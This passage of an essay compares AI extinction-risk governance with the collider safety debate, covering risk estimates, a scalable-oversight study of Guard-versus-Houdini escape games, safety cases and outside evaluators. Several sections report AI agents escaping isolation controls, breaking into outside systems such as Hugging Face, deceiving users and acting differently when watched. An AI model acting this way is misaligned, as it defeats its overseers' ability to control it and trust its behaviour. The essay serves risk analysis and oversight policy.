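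Specialists in AI safety may also be a biased sample, because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were also the least worried. Either learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people go and learn the arguments, but the survey doesn't show which. Particle physics has the opposite bias, since few people join the field thinking that colliders are dangerous.

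Survey answers can depend on how the question is asked. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that when its team asked more than 4,000 researchers simply what worried them most about AI, existential danger was not the main theme. This doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because someone can have other main worries and still think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction. It does suggest that most researchers were not focused on that number until they were asked for it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sets out the complaint that such surveys draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The survey's lead researcher replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was.

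An average can also hide how widely estimates of the risk vary. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates multiplied the uncertain steps that lead to a catastrophe and kept the whole range of possible results. The best estimate was about 1.6 per cent, and the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. When people's uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, a few high values largely determine the average. The average can therefore misrepresent what most people expect, but a decision based on expected deaths still has to use it.

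### Why argument failure matters less at 10 per cent

Ord and colleagues showed that a possible flaw in a safety argument can make a one-in-a-billion risk a thousand times higher. The table applies their example to larger risks, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and the same one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is.

| Risk according to the argument | Risk after allowing for a flaw | Change |
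|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million | Doubled |
| 0.12% | 0.12% | Almost none |
| 10% | 9.99% | Almost none |

Arguments about AI are surely less reliable than the physics of the LHC, so these chances are too generous. Suppose instead that the argument has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed and that a flawed argument leaves a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The 10 per cent estimate then becomes

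(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.01 × 0.1) = 9.1 per cent

Allowing for error in the argument raises the one-in-a-billion estimate a millionfold, to 0.1 per cent. There is no tested theory of AI to support a figure like one in a billion, so anyone who gives one has to be more certain than the collider's reviewers were, on much weaker evidence. The correction matters mainly for people who put the risk near zero. Someone who says 10 per cent has usually included their doubts already, so a separate allowance for error would count them twice.

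The familiar objections to tiny probabilities apply only in part to these estimates. Pascal's mugging depends on a minute chance, whereas a 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which nobody needs an unusual theory of value to take seriously. Even the sceptical forecasters' 0.12 per cent would amount to almost ten million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone. Critics have to argue that the estimates are wrong, because they can't reasonably dismiss such risks as too small to count.

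### The Compton constant

In 2025 Tegmark proposed that companies should calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI before they build one. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton's supposed limit on the risk from the first atomic bomb test. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, he thinks the companies should be responsible for a rigorous calculation, and that saying they feel good about it isn't enough. He also hoped that if several companies calculated the figure by an agreed method, the results would create political pressure for safety rules.

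The accompanying paper, by Tegmark and three of his students at MIT, takes a first step towards such a calculation. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied whether a weaker AI that people trust can supervise a stronger one that they don't. They treated this as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each player gets a rating like a chess player's, and the Guard's chance of winning is

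p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then had AI models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two arguing models is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, a model acts out an escape from a fictional AI company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens. They compared the results with the models' general ability to estimate how each side's skill grows as models become more capable. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters, while in Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than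 the inspector.

One proposal for controlling very capable AI is to use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one and, once people trust the second model, to use it to oversee a third. Smaller gaps between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 73 per cent. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game when the last model is 400 points more capable than the first.

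| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, oversight fails in 86 to 91 per cent of cases, which is close to Tegmark's figure of 90 per cent.

Engels and colleagues do not present these results as estimates of the Compton constant. The games are simple, and the researchers told the models to deceive, so the models may behave differently from an AI that learned to deceive during training. A model that can describe an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. The researchers suggest applying the method to more realistic tests, where the failure rate would be a better estimate of the constant.

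AI companies may face the risk of losing control repeatedly. If each new generation of AI brings a fresh chance p of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control after n generations is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10 per cent and one generation a year, that chance falls to a half in about six and a half years. With p at 1 per cent, it takes about 69 years. A company that reports only the risk from its next model would therefore leave out most of the danger, just as a collider's risk per collision doesn't give its total risk without the number of collisions.

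Several objections to the proposal follow from the collider debate. Crease would presumably call the constant a "fictive" probability, because no record of outcomes supports it. A calculated figure equals the risk only if the model of oversight is right. A company that announced a Compton constant of one in a million would have to show that its method had less than about a one-in-a-million chance of missing a disaster, and nobody has tested a method that well. The company would also be assessing its own work, with far more money at stake than CERN's reviewers had.

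The name "Compton constant" is awkward because Compton's figure had no known calculation behind it, and the paper's version of that figure is 90 times the one in the press report on Tegmark's proposal. Still, a bad calculation can be useful if the company publishes its steps, because critics can check them, which they can't do with an executive's statement of confidence. Critics found the mistakes in the collider papers because they could see the numbers.

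### How much risk from AI would be acceptable

Engels and colleagues cite safety limits from two other industries but set none for the Compton constant. The United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour and nuclear reactors to have a chance of core damage below 10⁻⁴ a year. The forecasters' 10 per cent risk by 2100 under rapid progress is equivalent to about 0.14 per cent a year, or fourteen times the reactor limit. Their 2 per cent risk under slow progress is equivalent to nearly three times that limit.

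Applying the reactor limit directly to AI is very lenient, because a damaged reactor can't kill a tenth of humanity. If a reactor accident killed 1,000 people, the limit would allow 0.1 expected deaths a year. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would reach the same expected deaths at a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ a year. Kent made this calculation with Britain's radiation rules, and no present method could show that an advanced AI system meets the limits it produces.

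Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and probably require action. Experts put 18 of the 24 risks in the study at or above that level if companies and governments carry on as they are, and five above it even with sensible precautions. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology reports that a majority of 111 national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* says the institute received support from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded.

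All these limits leave out the benefits, which are the strongest reason to treat AI differently from a collider. The acceptance threshold is B/(B + L), where B is the benefit and L is the loss from a catastrophe, both measured in lives, so a larger benefit justifies a larger risk. A collider's discoveries might be worth 1,000 lives, but AI could help to find treatments for diseases that kill millions. If AI saved 80 million lives, and the loss included only the eight billion people now alive, the threshold would be about 1 per cent. To justify a 10 per cent risk, AI would have to save almost 900 million lives.

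If future generations count, curing diseases matters much less than whether AI would prevent other global disasters. In the 2026 forecasts, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent if AI progress was rapid, with AI accounting for 10 percentage points of that. If progress was slow, the risk from AI was 2 per cent, about 30 per cent of the total. Subtracting AI's share leaves about 5 per cent for everything else in both cases, though medians don't subtract exactly. The panel apparently didn't expect faster AI to prevent many other catastrophes of that size, so the forecasts give little support to the claim that AI would offset its own risk by preventing other disasters.

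The decision is also usually about when to build advanced AI, not whether to build it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse. Someone who wants AI soon could reply that delay can also be deadly, as it might be if the passenger were on the way to hospital. If AI would prevent eight million deaths a year, a year's delay would mean eight million more deaths, about a thousandth of the people alive. The delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than a tenth of a percentage point. For someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent, a year of safety work would have to remove only a hundredth of the risk.

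### Agents that misbehave

AI developers can learn from small accidents, but the collider's physicists could not, because nobody has ever seen a strangelet or a microscopic black hole. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had misbehaved. Most dated from May or June. The news site Common Dreams describes a growing number of reports of agents escaping human control, breaking into outside computer systems and deceiving users.

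People who fear a disaster see these as early versions of it. Scribner's list of abilities includes evading oversight and gaining access to outside systems, and agents have now shown some of both without anyone intending it. In September Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

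The more reassuring reading is that the developer found the problems, published them and could correct them, which is how aviation became safe. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 said that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, as Scribner notes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and believes that future AI could kill everyone, still called the risk from current models "low".

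How much the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how likely they would have been anyway. Suppose someone thought there was a 5 per cent chance that AI is heading for catastrophe. If incidents like these were almost certain in that case but had only an even chance of happening otherwise, they would raise the figure to about 9 per cent. If complicated new software always misbehaves at first, the incidents would be equally likely either way, and the figure would stay at 5 per cent.

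The count of 19 isn't enough to settle this. It covers only what one company found and chose to publish, and nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many tasks the company's agents carried out. Even a known rate of small failures wouldn't give the rate of large ones. An agent that breaks a rule because it misread an instruction may become safer as it gets more capable, while one that breaks rules to reach a goal may become more dangerous. Developers can investigate which of these happened in each case and repeat the conditions to see if it happens again. The collider's reviewers couldn't do this and had to rely on evidence from old stars.

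## Testing AI safety cases by the collider's standards

Some AI companies now write safety cases, which engineers in dangerous industries have long used to justify running their systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. CERN's 2008 report was effectively a safety case, and the dispute over it raised questions that apply equally to AI: whether anyone fixed an acceptable risk beforehand, whether the argument allows for the possibility that it contains mistakes, whether its layers could fail together, and whether outsiders can check it and publish what they find.

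### What an AI safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could split that claim in two. One part is that the model wouldn't help anyone carry out ordinary cyberattacks, even with its safeguards removed, and the other is that it couldn't enable new kinds of attack. The developer then supports each part with further claims, which ultimately rest on the results of individual tests.

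This is an *inability* argument, because it tries to show that the model can't do the harm. CERN's reviewers made a similar argument that the collider couldn't destroy the Earth. But inability arguments get harder to make as AI improves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. For a model like that, the developer needs a *control* argument, that safeguards will stop the model from doing harm, or a *trustworthiness* argument, that the model won't try to do harm.

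OpenAI set out its approach that month in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power.

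OpenAI described the safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, models train in sealed environments with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before employees can use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. Staff then monitor it closely, and a public release requires further protection against misuse. A model must pass a review before each new stage.

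### Limits without numbers

OpenAI does set some limits in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous ability. The company won't release a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently" minimized the risk, and for a model at the Critical level, it must also do this during development. But these limits are based on what a model can do, and the framework doesn't specify how low the probability of disaster must be. OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, make the decision and can reject their own safety group's advice.

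A developer can also change its limits during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. Tightening the rules after an accident is sensible, but the same freedom would let a company loosen them when a valuable model fails to meet them.

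There is some evidence that the internal reviews are more than a formality. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A reviewer's approval means more if the reviewer sometimes withholds it, and no official review of a collider ever ended in a refusal. But outsiders can't tell from the quoted phrase how high the bar was.

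Anthropic rates its risks in words. Its August 2026 risk report raised the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had begun to reach the maximum score on its best tests. Without a number, nobody can compare "low" with a limit on expected deaths. If "low" means a one-in-a-million risk of death for eight billion people, the expected deaths come to 8,000, and if it means one in a thousand, they come to eight million.

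The same report disclosed that one of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed. The company then revised its rating of that risk. The gap is direct evidence that a safety argument can rest on a false assumption for most of a year. A record of such failures could also help the company estimate the chance of another.

### How confident a developer can be

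Barrett and colleagues looked for a way to quantify that chance. They compared a safety case to a weather forecast. If a forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny and such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty, people should have 95 per cent confidence in the forecast. That figure measures the forecaster's reliability, which is separate from the content of the forecast. Ord and colleagues likewise distinguished the risk estimated in a safety argument from the chance that the argument is sound.

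The method starts with a list of everything that could make a claim false, which safety engineers call "defeaters". For the claim that a model can't help hackers, one defeater might be that the testers failed to draw out its full ability. Someone then estimates how likely each claim is to be true. One simple way to combine the estimates is to multiply them, which assumes that the claims are independent. Another is to add up the probabilities that each claim is false, which gives a cautious estimate of the chance that at least one is false, whether or not the claims are independent.

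Barrett and colleagues tried both multiplying confidences and adding doubts on a fragment of a safety case with seven parts. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part. Multiplying gives 0.993⁷, or about 95.2 per cent confidence, and adding seven doubts of 0.7 per cent gives 4.9 per cent doubt. A case with 100 parts would need about 99.95 per cent confidence in each to reach the same 95 per cent overall. Barrett and colleagues thought even 99.3 per cent would be very hard to achieve for claims about how people will use a model in future.

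The individual estimates are the weakest part of the method. To make them less subjective, Barrett and colleagues had AI models play a panel of experts who give probabilities. Anyone can repeat the exercise and read the reasoning, which is an advantage over asking people. But getting the same estimates each time doesn't show that they are accurate, and AI models may share the blind spots of the system they are judging.

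Barrett and colleagues concluded that putting credible numbers on confidence is very difficult, but that trying to do it improves the safety case. A developer can rank the defeaters by how likely they are, how much they would damage the argument and how much work they would take to resolve. Barrett and colleagues also want people from outside the company to look for flaws, much as Ord and colleagues wanted devil's advocates. They said it was an open question whether any practical method can give enough confidence to rule out catastrophic harm.

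An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap is. Suppose a company argues in ten independent steps that a new model can't escape its control, and is 99 per cent sure of each step. The chance that at least one step is wrong is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

If a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model kills all eight billion people, the possibility of a flaw alone accounts for about 765,000 expected deaths. To reduce that to 1,000, the chance of a flaw would have to be one in 8,000, so the company could accept only about a one-in-80,000 chance that any given step is wrong.

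An AI company can also make its model less likely to do serious damage if the argument for its safety turns out to be wrong. CERN didn't have that option, because nobody can change what a stable black hole would do to the Earth. If a reliable way to shut the model down cut the chance that a flawed argument leads to disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, expected deaths would fall to about 7,650, even if nobody became more certain of the argument.

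### Layers that can fail together

OpenAI's shutdown system stops a job within 35 seconds of the order, so it only helps if monitoring first shows that the order is needed. Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents, notes in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that two outside groups had found vulnerabilities in the monitoring OpenAI had in place for its internal agents in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems.

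A capable model may also break through several safeguards by the same means. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes how, during a cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards for the test, so the models didn't face its full defences. But skill at hacking can defeat any software safeguard, which makes it a common cause of failure.

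Some of the evidence that a model is trustworthy has the same weakness. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, is examining four claims at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its safeguards.
2. Tough tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
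4. If a model were planning it, people could detect this in its reasoning.

These four claims offer less protection than four independent layers would, because the second and third rely heavily on the fourth. A model that had learned to conceal its aims might pass the tests and leave no trace in the records of staff use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI had shown that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or overseen. The physicists never had this problem, because a strangelet on the Moon would have behaved the same way whether or not anyone was looking.

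The first claim is more independent because reviewers can check it against the training data and records without relying on the model's behaviour. Cutting off the internet during training is also a good safeguard because it works whatever the model's goals are, provided nobody has left a connection open.

### What outside reviewers can see and publish

Until recently, outside groups mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this comes too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before then. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during development, so a test of the final model couldn't have caught it.

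In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

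These terms are better than those for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic didn't, and it made no redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four assessors. The table sets out what they are examining and the main limits on their work.

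| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
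| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The restriction on Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, affects the models that matter most, because the most capable ones often stay inside OpenAI for months. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, but it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

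That is less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

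Critics also doubt the reviewers' independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. This criticism resembles Johnson's complaint about particle physicists and can be answered in a similar way, by checking whether the reviewers ever find against the company.

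### METR corrects a risk report

METR did so in November 2026. In its public report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

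METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report had understated how much AI was accelerating progress. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

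The correction resembles Kent's in 2000, when the RHIC committee withdrew the phrase "a comfortable margin of error". In both cases, the critic changed how reassuring the document was without overturning its conclusion. But Kent could find the problem from the published paper alone, while METR needed a document that the public can't read.

METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it once before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report, which used a small survey of staff as part of its case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

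METR's own findings are hard to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details could show rival companies how to speed up.

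CERN could publish everything because nobody was racing to build the same collider, and there was no danger in anyone learning how to calculate the growth of a black hole. McCandlish's reason is therefore a real one, although it also protects the company from criticism. Bot Mutiny reports, citing METR's account of its work, that partway through the work Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and improving its models. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

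### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

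The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, they said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company that holds dangerous technology needs confidentiality rules, and safety researchers can break them. But the effect on outside review doesn't depend entirely on who is right. If employees believe that talking to an assessor could get them fired, they will say less, and the assessor may mistake their silence for a lack of problems. OpenAI could reduce this risk by setting out in advance what employees may tell assessors. Apollo Research has disclosed that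 OpenAI requires assessors to notify it before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved. That rule is clear, but it does little to encourage candour.

### Audits and the power to say no

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company can end them. Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The requirement takes effect in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a safety case is poor, but it does not in itself give anyone the power to stop a model.

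Three proposals in the US Congress would give the federal government that power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026.

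The LHC never faced a regulator of this kind. But a rule that applies only at release would not cover the period when a company trains a model and uses it internally. Evaluators inside the company could cover that period if the law gave them a way to stop the work.

The government already has some informal influence. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve customers one at a time because of security concerns, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules and a California bill on standards for AI auditors.

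### The case against demanding proof

A regulator who demanded proof that an advanced AI model carried a risk below one in a billion would in effect ban the technology. Anyone who favors a ban should argue for it openly, because a developer can't meet the demand by writing a better safety case.

OpenAI argues for a looser standard, in which governments set safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn, so that "perfect does not become the enemy of good". That is reasonable for harms people can recover from, but not for human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Barrett and colleagues suggest a principle that covers both cases, that the confidence a safety case needs should rise with the harm the system could do.

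Delay also creates safety risks. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help people find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers have equally good tools. If a careful company held back its best model for a year, attackers might get a similar one elsewhere before the weaknesses were fixed. This is a stronger argument for a staggered release that gives defenders early access than for releasing the model to everyone at once.

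Short delays don't seem to put a developer far behind its competitors. OpenAI put off its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and it remained one of the leading developers.

A long delay by one company is riskier, because a less careful rival may take the lead. Suppose a careful developer has an 80 per cent chance of building the most powerful system first, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and a careless rival would bring a 3 per cent chance. The total risk is

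(0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 3%) = 1.4 per cent

If the careful developer pauses and halves its own risk, but its chance of being first falls to 40 per cent, the total risk rises to 2 per cent. If a law made both developers pause, and each halved its risk and kept its original chance of being first, the total would fall to 0.7 per cent. The argument about rivals is therefore a good reason for a company not to pause alone for long, but also a reason to want rules that bind its competitors, including those in other countries.
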